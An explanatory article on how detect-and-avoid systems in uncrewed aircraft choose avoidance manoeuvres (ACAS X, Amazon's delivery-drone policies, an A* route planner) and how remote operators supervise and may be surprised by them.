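# How remote operators understand and supervise automatic collision avoidance in uncrewed aircraft

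## What detect-and-avoid systems do and what the remote operator is for

A detect-and-avoid (DAA) system is the sensors and software that an uncrewed aircraft uses to detect other aircraft and keep away from them. Uncrewed aircraft range from large military types such as the Reaper to inspection and delivery drones that weigh a few kilograms. Many fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the remote operator, the person responsible for the aircraft in flight, cannot see it directly. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the DAA system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. When their paths converge, the system warns the operator and shows or commands an avoidance manoeuvre. In some designs it also flies the manoeuvre, often within seconds.

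### The duty to see and avoid

US rules require pilots in a cockpit to see and avoid other aircraft and to give way to those with the right of way, and the rules for small drones impose a similar duty (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*). An aircraft that must give way has to do so early enough that the one with the right of way doesn't need to swerve.

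An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to look out for other aircraft, so a detect-and-avoid (DAA) system does this electronically. A camera is a poor substitute for a pilot's eyes. Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, tested 21 military drone pilots on a simulated aircraft similar to a Predator B, and described the nose-camera picture at the ground station as a "soda straw" view.

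Human eyesight sets a modest standard. Underhill and colleagues model the rate λ at which a pilot spots another aircraft as

λ = β (A / r²) exp(−2.996 r / R)

where A is the area the target presents to the viewer, r its distance, R the visibility, and β a measure of how effectively pilots search, which comes from flight tests. Doubling the distance cuts the rate to a quarter or less. Small targets fare just as badly, so a drone operator cannot count on a helicopter pilot to notice the drone and turn away.

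### How far is well clear?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) expects pilots to keep "well clear" of other traffic but doesn't specify a distance, and software needs one. According to Santiago and Mueller, the distance must be large enough to avoid triggering the intruder's collision-avoidance equipment or worrying its pilot, but small enough that the uncrewed aircraft does not make wide detours through other traffic. Their 2015 trials used 0.8 nautical miles, 400 ft and 40 seconds.

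For large uncrewed aircraft the numbers have since changed. In a 2023 NASA paper, Smith, Rorie and colleagues, in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, give well clear as 4,000 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, with about 35 seconds on top. The seconds count down to the closest point of approach (CPA): the moment, and the two positions, at which the aircraft will be nearest each other on their predicted paths. For two aircraft in straight, steady flight the time to CPA is

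t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

where r is now the intruder's position relative to the ownship, as a vector, and v its relative velocity. The time term gives fast traffic a wider berth. Two aircraft flying straight at each other with a closing speed of 300 knots cover about 17,700 ft in 35 seconds, so they lose well clear while still some three nautical miles apart. The 4,000 ft limit alone would leave them eight seconds.

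In a near mid-air collision (NMAC), two aircraft come much closer, within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Engineers count NMACs in simulation as a proxy for real collisions.

The volume for small drones is smaller and has no time term. Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, give its horizontal distance as 2,000 ft, citing DO-396, from the US aviation standards body RTCA, and the 2020 edition of F3442, from the standards organisation ASTM. Riedel (2025), in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, gives the vertical distance as 250 ft and explains that there is no time term because a time threshold contributes little at low closing speeds.

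| Encounter | Well clear, horizontal | Well clear, vertical | Time term | NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large uncrewed aircraft, en route, intruder broadcasting its position (DO-365C) | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s | 500 ft by 100 ft in NASA's account; ICAO uses 150 ft vertically |
| Large uncrewed aircraft, European standard ED-271, intruder reporting no avoidance system | 3,038 ft | 500 ft | varies with altitude | 500 ft by 150 ft |
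| Small drone against crewed aircraft (DO-396 and F3442-23) | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | none | 500 ft by 100 ft |
| Small drone against small drone (DO-396) | no requirement | no requirement | none | 50 ft by 15 ft |

The definition in the small-drone row may still change. ASTM published a new edition of F3442 in May 2025, and its plan for the next one, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), includes guidance on "new probabilistic definitions" of a loss of well clear. The 2,000 ft cylinder comes from the earlier editions and from DO-396. Whether it suits human operators was also unresolved when ASSURE, a university research alliance sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up the project *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements (A68_A11L.UAS.117)*. The project description lists remote-pilot usability and sensor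 limits among the factors nobody had yet assessed together. Unifly (2026), a participating company, announced in January 2026 that it had completed its share of the project.

### One encounter in order

ASSURE's *Small UAS Detect and Avoid Requirements* (2022) divides detect-and-avoid into detecting, tracking, evaluating and manoeuvring. The timings below come from Smith and colleagues, who put 12 helicopter pilots in a fixed-base simulator of a 120-knot electric aircraft with ACAS Xr, a collision-avoidance system for rotorcraft. These timings apply to a crewed aircraft and the large separation volume, so a small drone's timeline will differ.

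The encounter begins when a sensor detects the intruder. Cooperative intruders answer radio interrogations with a transponder or broadcast their position over ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). Non-cooperative intruders do neither, so the uncrewed aircraft has to find them with radar, cameras, lidar or microphones, which leaves less warning time. Santiago and Mueller gave their simulated drone a radar that reached six nautical miles and 110 degrees to either side of the nose, and alerts about non-cooperative traffic tended to come later and leave the pilot with a harder problem.

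Tracking software combines successive measurements to estimate the intruder's position and motion. The estimate contains errors, partly because transponders report altitude in coarse steps and bearing is difficult to estimate from their signals (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The software then projects both aircraft forward to their closest point of approach (CPA). Santiago and Mueller's system had the ownship's intended route but could only project the intruder in a straight line from its last position and velocity. If the intruder turns a moment later, a sensible avoidance manoeuvre can look pointless.

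About 90 seconds before the closest point of approach (CPA), ACAS Xr raised a caution alert and displayed remain-well-clear guidance, which is early, advisory guidance that helps the operator stay outside the well-clear boundary. The guidance appeared as avoidance bands, yellow regions that mark headings and vertical speeds the aircraft should not take. The operator can choose any option outside the bands, or wait.

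If the conflict persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows about 30 seconds before the CPA. An RA is a command, such as "climb" or "turn left", intended to prevent an NMAC. ACAS Xr assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds, turns at 3 degrees per second and climbs or descends at 1,000 ft per minute. The remaining 25 seconds allow a turn of 75 degrees or a height change of about 400 ft, ignoring the time the aircraft takes to reach those rates. ACAS Xr may later strengthen or reverse the command, or add a turn to a climb.

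Once the danger has passed, the system reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict and can return to course. In the automated runs, the simulator waited until this message had appeared and all bands had disappeared, then waited five more seconds before returning control to the autopilot, which flew to the old waypoint. NASA's researchers had to write this logic because ACAS Xr does not include it. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues stress that the standards in general specify the avoidance manoeuvre but not the return. A badly timed return can lead to livelock, in which the aircraft repeatedly turns away from its route and back towards it without getting past the intruder.

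### The systems and their standards

The late, directive part of this sequence predates civil drones. TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, entered service in 1990, and ICAO requires it on turbine-powered aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh over 5,700 kg. It interrogates nearby transponders, warns the crew of traffic and then issues resolution advisories (RAs), which command only vertical manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS on one of two aircraft cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold. Engineers express such results as a risk ratio, the number of unsafe encounters with the system divided by the number without it, which here would be about 0.125. As traffic grew denser, TCAS produced more and more nuisance alerts, a problem that operators of newer systems may recognise.

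ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, is a family of successors to TCAS that replaces its hand-written rules with a table of penalties that engineers compute in advance. ACAS Xa, for airliners, follows RTCA's DO-385. ACAS Xu, for large uncrewed aircraft, follows DO-386 and provides both remain-well-clear guidance and RAs. ACAS sXu, for small uncrewed aircraft, follows DO-396. ACAS Xr, for rotorcraft, was still in development when Riedel surveyed the field in April 2025. The uncrewed and rotorcraft versions can command turns as well as climbs and descents.

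NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) handles the early, advisory part of detect-and-avoid. It is a reference implementation of the alerting and guidance requirements in RTCA's DO-365, whose revision C of September 2022 leaves collision avoidance to a separate system. DAIDALUS computes manoeuvre guidance bands and leaves the pilot to choose the direction. When Romani de Oliveira and colleagues simulated it without a pilot, they had to add their own rule, always climb and never descend, before their aircraft could manoeuvre vertically.

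### What changes for a small drone

The current small-drone standard, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), applies to uncrewed aircraft no more than 25 ft across that fly below 100 knots, typically under about 1,200 ft. It assumes that air traffic control does not keep aircraft separated. Other aircraft at those heights include helicopters, crop dusters and ultralights, and some do not broadcast their position.

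Light airframes can carry only light sensors. ASSURE's 2022 report says that on-board systems are inexpensive but have difficulty reaching the required performance, while ground-based systems reach it but cost more and usually need more staff. In the report's simulations, sensor range and field of view were the detect-and-avoid characteristics that most affected whether the aircraft stayed well clear. The aircraft's speed and the time needed to start a manoeuvre also had a strong effect.

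The drone is also solely responsible for avoiding other aircraft. DO-396 forbids it to use a transponder or transmit ADS-B, and assumes that pilots of crewed aircraft will not see it either. Riedel finds the reasoning sound, since two aircraft that manoeuvre without coordination can be in more danger than if only one reacts, but he wants the assumption checked against future research and operational data.

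ACAS sXu issues a single type of alert for both keeping well clear and preventing a collision. The operator therefore doesn't get the separate early alert that gave pilots in NASA's simulator about a minute before the RA. How much time remains depends on the design. On timing, the 2023 edition of ASTM's standard required only that the alert come no later than the loss of well clear. A drone at 40 knots and a light aircraft at 100 knots flying head-on close at about 236 ft per second, so an alert at 2,000 ft comes eight and a half seconds before they meet. ACAS Xr allows five seconds for a human response, which would leave three and a half. Designers can set the alert earlier, but this produces more nuisance alerts.

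Low altitude also complicates the choice of manoeuvre. ACAS sXu can represent hills and masts as stationary traffic, but its developers did not optimise it to avoid them. It gives priority to avoiding real aircraft, because a drone that hits the ground does less harm than one that hits an occupied aircraft. An operator who does not know this could easily mistake a deliberate descent for a malfunction. An operator with only a map and telemetry has no independent view of the scene to check, and the map does not show intruders that the sensors have missed. Operators also get little practice, since the expected rate of encounters with light crewed aircraft in ASTM's standard is no more than one every four days on average.

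### Four roles for the person

The operator may fly the manoeuvre by reading the guidance and commanding the aircraft. According to Smith and colleagues, US standards for large aircraft assume that the operator does this for remain-well-clear alerts, and permit an automatic response only to resolution advisories (RAs).

In another arrangement, the software works out a manoeuvre and the operator approves it. Some of Santiago and Mueller's displays came close to this. They showed a recommended manoeuvre that the pilot could execute or ignore. Approval keeps the decision with a person, but waiting for an answer uses some of the available time.

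In the third role, the aircraft acts first and the operator watches, and can override the automatic manoeuvre by stopping or replacing it. In Smith and colleagues' automated condition, the simulated aircraft began to follow each RA within one second. The pilot could take over at any point by moving the control stick, and could restart the automatic response with a button while the RA was still active.

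Finally, a person might review the manoeuvre only afterwards, from a log. ASTM updated the incident-log requirements in the 2025 edition of F3442 and plans to refine them again. Where one operator supervises many aircraft, this review may be the only time anyone looks at some manoeuvres. ASSURE's 2022 report advised planners to anticipate BVLOS flight with no human pilot at all, because of the number of flights expected.

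An operator who flies the manoeuvre has to work out what to do, while one who approves, watches or reviews it has to judge what the software has done or is about to do. That judgement requires some expectation of what the software should do.

### Surprise

A surprising manoeuvre is one whose direction, timing or purpose the operator did not predict or cannot explain. The manoeuvre itself may be safe, but the operator's reaction to it, at the time or later, can be dangerous.

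A surprised operator may wrongly override an avoidance maneuver. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told an airliner's crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded a climb. The crew, who faced conflicting instructions and not surprise alone, followed the controller. They collided with another airliner that was descending on its own TCAS command. A remote operator whose drone seems to turn the wrong way faces a similar choice between trusting the system and trusting other information about the traffic. Overrides are not always mistakes. For example, some pilots in Smith and colleagues' study stopped following descend commands because they judged the ground too close.

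Operators can also make the opposite error and miss a failure. An operator who has seen many odd-looking manoeuvres end well has little reason to step in when the next one results from a faulty sensor or a false track. The power to override offers little protection against a bad manoeuvre unless the operator can tell what a correct one would look like.

Surprise may also reduce operators' trust over many flights. Riedel reports that pilots who receive many nuisance alerts can start to ignore them, a known problem with TCAS II. Repeated unexplained manoeuvres could plausibly have the same effect, though this evidence concerns only alerts. An operator who no longer trusts the system might then override good manoeuvres as well as bad ones.

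## How the aircraft chooses an avoidance manoeuvre

To predict a manoeuvre, an operator has to know roughly what the software bases its choice on, which differs a good deal between designs. ACAS X selects a manoeuvre every second using a table of penalties that engineers computed long before the flight. Amazon's delivery drone calculates one direction with a few lines of vector geometry and then holds it. A planner from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) searches for a complete route around the traffic and follows it unless something changes.

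### ACAS X as a decision problem

TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, follows rules that a pilot could work through on paper. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, compares a standard climb with a standard descent, each starting after a five-second pilot delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point of approach (CPA). It then issues the gentlest command in that direction that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the requirement is 400 ft, and TCAS chooses a descent at 1,500 ft per minute over one at 2,500 ft per minute because the slower descent is sufficient. The weakness of this method is that it relies on a single prediction of the aircraft's paths.

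ACAS X allows for many futures. Its designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions in which the next situation depends on the present one, on the action taken and on chance. The model needs a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The value of an action, in the form given by Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, is

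Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. An action's value, Q*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the situations it may lead to, assuming the best choice at every later step. The software issues the action with the highest Q*.

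In practice, the rewards are penalties. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) incurs a very large one, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory incurs a small one. In an invented example, an NMAC incurs 10,000 penalty points and an alert incurs 100. If staying silent leaves a 2% chance of an NMAC and a climb command leaves 0.5%, the average penalty is 200 points for staying silent and 150 for the command, so the software commands a climb. If both risks are halved, the average penalties are 100 and 125 points, so the software waits. When the software issues a command therefore depends on how the designers set the penalties, which Katz and colleagues stress need careful tuning.

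The software penalises reversing a command, so it replaces a climb with a descent only when the descent is clearly better. The state includes the previous advisory so that the software can apply this penalty. Two encounters with identical geometry can therefore produce different commands if the aircraft was already climbing on an advisory in one of them.

Engineers solve the value equation by dynamic programming, working backwards from the CPA. At zero seconds to the CPA, the aircraft are either in an NMAC or not. For the time step before that, the engineers calculate the chance that each action in each state leads to each of those final states, which gives the action's value. They repeat this for each earlier step, back to the start of the encounter. They model the intruder's random accelerations with a bell curve centred on zero. They model the pilot's delay with a geometric distribution,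 so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to at every step.

Katz and colleagues map the best action in a simplified version of the system that can only command a climb, command a descent or issue no advisory. When a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it, the best action is no advisory, because a command would add a small penalty without helping. No advisory is also best much earlier in the encounter if both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, because the intruder could still end up above or below and a command issued then could be the wrong one.

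### Two tables instead of one

ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, has one model for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice. Each model represents the other dimension only by a time, τ. The vertical state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The horizontal state consists of the range, the bearing to the intruder, the relative heading, the two horizontal speeds, the previous advisory, and τ, which here is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

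Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) report in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* that the designers separated the horizontal and vertical logic because they considered the combined problem too large to be tractable. An experimental table from the 2022 paper on speed advisories, which uses the same variables as the horizontal logic, has 71 values of range, 121 of bearing, 121 of relative heading, 94 of ownship speed, 4 of intruder speed, 4 previous actions and 10 values of τ. This gives about 15.6 billion states. Replacing τ with ten values each of height difference, ownship vertical speed and intruder vertical speed would multiply the total by a hundred. ACAS Xu's own tables, which use a coarser grid for ownship speed, take up 5 GB.

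Because ACAS Xu calculates horizontal and vertical manoeuvres separately, it never optimises a manoeuvre in all three dimensions at once. It can issue a turn and a climb together or select one of them according to the situation, but each calculation represents the other dimension only as the time left before separation in that dimension is lost.

### From table to command

Because the sensors are imperfect, the tracking module supplies a belief state, which is a set of possible states with a probability for each. For each action, the software looks up its value in every possible state and averages these values, weighted by probability. The method handles uncertainty about the intruder's current position separately from uncertainty about its future movements, which the engineers have already built into the table.

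The software then adjusts these averages with "online costs", which cover requirements that don't fit easily into the MDP. One discourages descents close to the ground, and others depend on the type of aircraft. If both aircraft carry compatible systems, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a restriction such as "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Turn Left". The receiving aircraft applies a large cost to every action that would break the restriction.

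When there are several intruders, the software looks up each action's value against each intruder separately and keeps the lowest. It then selects the action whose lowest value is highest. Katz and colleagues describe a case with two intruders at equal distances on either side of the ownship. Turning left and turning right could end equally badly, so the aircraft doesn't manoeuvre. An operator who sees two threats and no response may suspect a fault, even though the software is working as its designers intended.

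The system outputs a short command. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) analyses a version with 16 vertical advisories, including "do not climb at more than 2,000 ft per minute", plus "clear of conflict". *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five outputs for ACAS Xu's horizontal logic: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

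ACAS Xu derives its earlier remain-well-clear guidance from the same cost tables. A procedure called rollout uses them to estimate how choosing a given heading would raise the collision risk, and compares this estimate with the required alert times. The resulting guidance includes 13 horizontal avoidance bands, each 15 degrees wide, covering 97.5 degrees to either side of the current track.

ACAS Xu recalculates both the bands and the resolution advisories (RAs) every second. Stroeve and colleagues point out that both depend on the relative positions and speeds of the aircraft and may change frequently. The reversal penalty steadies the RAs somewhat, but no rule keeps a command in place once another action has a better value.

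### What ACAS sXu changes

ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, keeps this approach. It uses the same horizontal state variables as ACAS Xu and a one-second time step. A remote pilot can carry out its advice, or the aircraft can respond automatically. Because small aircraft climb and descend more slowly than airliners, its vertical advisories use lower climb and descent rates, and it compensates with turns.

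The biggest change is that other drones count as intruders, as well as crewed aircraft. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) describes ACAS sXu as a decentralised system that helps a small drone avoid both, using its own sensors or a data link between the aircraft. Two drones have an NMAC only if they come within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically, so a manoeuvre that brings them within 100 ft of each other may count as a success, though it would look alarming to anyone used to crewed aircraft. ASTM adopted a matching drone-to-drone measure in its 2025 standard but left the required performance to be set later.

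RTCA's American standard for ACAS sXu does not establish whether the system suits European airspace. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announced an industry assessment of the system's feasibility in the European Union, including its compatibility with U-space, Europe's set of traffic services for drones.

### Why the drone doesn't just stop

Many small drones can hover, so an operator might expect one to brake and let the intruder pass. In a 2022 paper, Katz and colleagues tested this idea in simulated encounters with fixed-wing aircraft and rotorcraft. They built a Markov decision process (MDP) logic that could only tell the aircraft to speed up or slow down, at one-sixteenth of the acceleration due to gravity, and compared it with horizontal and vertical logics.

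In the main set of encounters, the logic that used only speed changes had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times higher than the other logics. It also alerted three to four times as often in a second set, because its mild braking takes a long time to open a gap. Slowing down only delays a collision with an intruder coming head-on at the same height. In encounters that began with the ownship hovering, the risk ratio was 0.209 for speed changes, 0.172 for turns and 0.028 for climbs and descents.

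They had future rotorcraft and air taxis in mind, and limited braking partly for passenger comfort. A delivery drone could brake harder, so the disadvantage may be smaller, though the head-on problem would remain. Amazon's engineers also chose not to change forward speed.

### Amazon's one-shot manoeuvre

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Prime Air selects a last-resort manoeuvre for a small drone at low altitude. The drone's sensors can reliably detect and track aircraft that do not broadcast their position only at ranges under a kilometre, which leaves seconds to decide. The aircraft it encounters, such as patrol helicopters and paramotors, are also less predictable than airliners because they turn often and a short track gives a poor estimate of their speed and direction.

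The drone has little room as well. The engineers confine the manoeuvre to a tube around the planned route, a few tens of metres across, so that it does not carry the drone into obstacles or another drone's path. The shape of the manoeuvre is fixed:

1. Initiate: the drone moves sideways, up, down or diagonally to the edge of the tube.
2. Stay: it flies along the edge, parallel to its route, for longer than the greatest time to the CPA that the system is designed to handle.
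3. Return: it moves back to the planned route.

The drone keeps as close as possible to its planned forward speed throughout the manoeuvre. Changing speed might sometimes be safer, but steady progress makes traffic on commercial drone routes easier to manage.

The software has only the direction left to choose, and it does so once, when the alert occurs. The authors argue that revising a manoeuvre already under way would bring little benefit in the time available, and they do not study it. In their simulations, the drone starts its return 20 seconds after the manoeuvre begins. An operator who knew the direction could therefore predict nearly everything else.

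The avoidance software uses the drone's planned path and an estimate of the intruder's position and velocity. It predicts the closest point of approach (CPA) by projecting the intruder forward at constant velocity, then calculates the miss vector m, which points from the drone to the intruder at the CPA. Callari and colleagues compare two ways to choose an avoidance direction from m.

The more obvious policy is to steer away from the CPA, meaning away from where the intruder will be when it is nearest. The manoeuvre may not change forward speed, so the software first removes the part of m that lies along the drone's path:

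p = m − (m · v̂ₒ) v̂ₒ

Here v̂ₒ is a vector of length one in the direction of the drone's planned velocity at the CPA. The direction of the manoeuvre is the opposite of what remains:

d = −p / |p|

The alternative is to steer away from a "plane of danger", the plane that contains both the drone's planned velocity and the intruder's estimated velocity v̂ᵢ, also scaled to length one. The cross product of the two is perpendicular to that plane:

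n = (v̂ₒ × v̂ᵢ) / |v̂ₒ × v̂ᵢ|

d = −sgn(m · n) n

The sign function sgn equals +1 or −1, and ensures that the drone leaves the plane on the side away from the intruder.

Moving perpendicular to the plane containing the two aircraft's velocities suits a drone that tracks other aircraft by camera. A camera measures the direction to an aircraft accurately but its distance poorly, so errors in the estimated position and velocity lie mainly along the line of sight. When the aircraft are still far apart compared with the predicted miss distance, the line of sight lies close to the plane of the two velocities. The other aircraft's predicted positions therefore scatter much more within the plane than out of it, and moving perpendicular to the plane takes the drone away from all of them. A Doppler radar tends to measure distance well and angles poorly, so this reasoning would not apply to a drone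 that relied on one.

### One encounter, two directions

An example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose the drone is flying north at 20 m/s and the intruder east at 50 m/s, with a miss vector of (100, 40, 20) m, measured north, east and down. At the CPA, the intruder will be 100 m ahead of the drone, 40 m to its right and 20 m below it. The two aircraft will be 108 m apart horizontally and 20 m apart vertically, close enough to count as an NMAC.

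To steer away from the CPA, the software drops the northward part and keeps p = (0, 40, 20). Its length is 44.7 m, so

d = −(0, 40, 20) / 44.7 = (0, −0.89, −0.45)

The drone moves mostly left and partly up. In a tube with a radius of 30 m, it ends up about 27 m to the left of its route and 13 m above it.

For the plane of danger, the velocity directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their cross product is n = (0, 0, 1), which points straight down. The product m · n is 20, a positive number, so the intruder is on the lower side of the plane and

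d = −(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, −1)

The drone climbs 30 m without turning. On a flat map, its symbol would continue north, and only an altitude reading would show the manoeuvre.

If the prediction is exact and the drone reaches the edge of the tube in time, moving left and up leaves the two aircraft about 122 m apart at their closest, compared with 119 m for climbing alone. This small advantage disappears only when the estimate contains errors. Ten seconds before closest approach, the intruder is 300 m ahead of the drone, 460 m to its left and 20 m below. It is about 550 m away and almost level with the drone, so a 50 m error in distance shifts its estimated position about 42 m sideways but less than 2 m vertically. At the predicted closest approach, the sideways error is as large as the 40 m offset that justifies moving left, while the height difference that justifies climbing has hardly changed.

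The software has exceptions for cases where the formulas become unreliable, and none of them applies here:

| Check | Exception applies if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's speed | below 3 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Angle between the two paths | within 3° of parallel or opposite | 90° |
| Miss vector across the drone's path | under 1 m | 44.7 m |
| Intruder's distance from the plane of danger | under 1 m | 20 m |
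| Chosen direction, projected across the drone's path at the alert | length under 0.3 | 1 |

The last check matters only if the planned route turns by more than 72.5 degrees between the alert and the CPA, so it doesn't matter here because the drone flies straight.

The exceptions could still puzzle an operator. When two aircraft meet almost head-on, the plane of danger is poorly defined, so the drone climbs or descends away from the intruder's predicted height. If that height is within a metre of the drone's own, the drone descends. It also generally takes the downward side when the intruder's predicted position is too close to the plane of danger to tell which side the intruder is on. If an object barely moves and lies directly in the drone's path, the drone manoeuvres sideways, because the object may be the top of a mobile-phone mast that the software has mistaken for an aircraft.

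### How well the two policies worked

Callari and colleagues tested both policies on 10,000 simulated encounters, each flown once without an avoidance manoeuvre and once with one. The simulator flew representative missions using an exact model of the flight controller in Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. Helicopter, fixed-wing and ultralight tracks came from statistical models developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and balloon tracks came from a model the team built. A detector model reproduced the on-board system's detection rate and position errors ten times a second and sent its reports to the tracking software that the drone uses.

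The tube had a circular cross-section with a radius of 30 m. A helicopter, aeroplane or ultralight counted as colliding with the drone if it came within 7 m horizontally and 3.5 m vertically. A balloon counted as colliding if it came within 17.5 m. The percentages in the table are risk ratios.

| Intruder | Collisions without a manoeuvre | Steering away from the CPA | Steering away from the plane of danger |
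|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 (0.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 (16.2%) | 16 (6.8%) |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 (18.6%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| Ultralights | 62 | 20 (32.3%) | 5 (8.1%) |
| All | 980 | 81 (8.3%) | 34 (3.5%) |

The manoeuvre itself caused some of the remaining collisions. Steering away from the CPA caused 48 collisions in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely, and steering away from the plane of danger caused 9. In a direct comparison, 56 encounters ended in a collision only under the CPA policy and 9 only under the plane policy. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

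The overall risk ratios make both policies look more effective than they are against other aircraft, because balloons are easy to avoid and account for well over half the collisions that occur without a manoeuvre. Leaving balloons out raises the risk ratio from 8.3% to 19% for the CPA policy and from 3.5% to 8% for the plane policy. The authors did not weight the aircraft types by how often a drone would meet them, and they recommend the separate figures for each type to anyone with a different mix of traffic. The ultralight result is based on few collisions, and its 95% upper limit under the plane policy is 17%.

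These percentages are also not comparable with risk ratios based on NMACs, such as the limit of 0.18 that Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues quote from ASTM for small drones and cooperative intruders. The NMAC zone extends 500 ft (about 150 m) to the side, so a 30 m sideways manoeuvre can take a drone out of it only if the drone is near the edge. Amazon's drone could therefore avoid a collision in this simulation and still have an NMAC.

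Which policy is better also depends on the shape of the tube. The authors repeated the test with a flatter tube that still allowed 30 m to either side but only 15 m up or down. The order reversed, and steering away from the CPA had the lower risk ratio, at 8.8% compared with 12.7% for steering away from the plane of danger. The plane policy had chosen a mostly vertical direction in the large majority of encounters, so the flatter tube halved the distance the drone could move. A height limit or tall obstacles along the route could therefore make the apparently safer policy the worse one. The authors suggest that future versions consider how far the drone can move in each direction. Neither policy yet accounts for how the manoeuvre itself shifts the CPA.

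### Planning the whole route

ACAS X and Amazon's policies both predict the intruder's path from its present motion. In *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025), the aircraft also share where they plan to go. The paper's planner handles horizontal manoeuvres of large uncrewed aircraft and produces one complete path to the destination.

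It first checks for a conflict by calculating a risk cost for each pair of aircraft along their predicted paths:

c = k₁ exp(−½ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ))

In this formula, xᵢ and xⱼ are the two predicted positions, Q describes how uncertain the distance between them is, and k₁, set to 3 in the paper, controls how cautious the planner is. The cost is highest when the aircraft coincide and falls as they separate. In the paper's example, which assumes position errors of 600 m along each aircraft's track and 400 m across it, two aircraft on tracks crossing at right angles have a cost of 3 at zero distance, about 1.15 at 1 km and 0.06 at 2 km. The planner adds up the cost over the next 180 seconds and declares a conflict if the total reaches 5.

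All the aircraft in the encounter then share their planned routes, and one of them, or a ground station, plans for everyone. It divides the flight into steps of 10 seconds. At the end of each step the aircraft can go straight on or turn 20 degrees left or right, so ten steps already allow 59,049 different paths. The planner uses A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm, to avoid trying them all. A* gives each point n on a possible path the score

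f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

and always extends the path with the lowest score. The cost so far, g(n), rises by 1 for every step flown plus the risk cost at that point. The remaining cost, h(n), is the number of steps that a straight flight to the destination would take. No real path can be shorter than that, so h(n) never overestimates, and this guarantees that A* finds the cheapest path the grid allows.

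An aircraft at 120 knots covers about 617 m in one step. A point five steps from the start and ten from the destination scores 15 if there is no traffic nearby. If one of the five steps ends 1 km from a crossing intruder, the score rises by about 1.15. An extra step adds only 1, so a route that takes one more step to stay well away from the intruder scores lower and is preferred. The resulting route balances detour against risk over the whole flight, whereas the avoidance bands of ACAS Xu mark only the headings to avoid at the moment.

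The planner adjusts one aircraft's path at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the paths settle. In encounters between two aircraft, it adjusts the one coming from the right last so that the other does most of the avoiding, in line with right-of-way rules. It plans again only if it detects a new conflict or an aircraft strays too far from its planned position or heading.

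Stroeve and Kroon compared the A* planner with ACAS Xu's remain-well-clear guidance in simulation. In each of eight encounters, two large uncrewed aircraft flew at 8,000 ft and 120 or 140 knots on straight paths that would have ended in a collision. Each system was tested in 8,000 runs with sensor errors, varying response delays or both. Aircraft using ACAS Xu lost well clear in 25% of runs and flew an average of 8.5 km further than planned, partly because of livelock. Aircraft using the A* planner never lost well clear and flew an average of about 0.9 km further than planned. The average miss distance was about 2.1 km for both systems. The planner started to give guidance about 190 seconds before the original CPA, compared with 100 seconds for ACAS Xu, and often turned one aircraft towards the other early so that it passed behind.

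The test conditions favoured the planner. The authors describe these encounters as problematic for ACAS Xu, and their simulated pilot followed the ACAS Xu bands exactly, turning back towards the route as soon as they allowed. Pilots in an earlier human-in-the-loop simulation did not get into livelock. The aircraft shared positions and routes instantaneously, and in the runs with sensor errors ACAS Xu also used transponder bearings whose errors had a standard deviation of 12 degrees, which the planner did not use. The result shows how much shared routes can help when everyone has them. Most of the nine remote pilots who later watched videos of both systems preferred the planned route.

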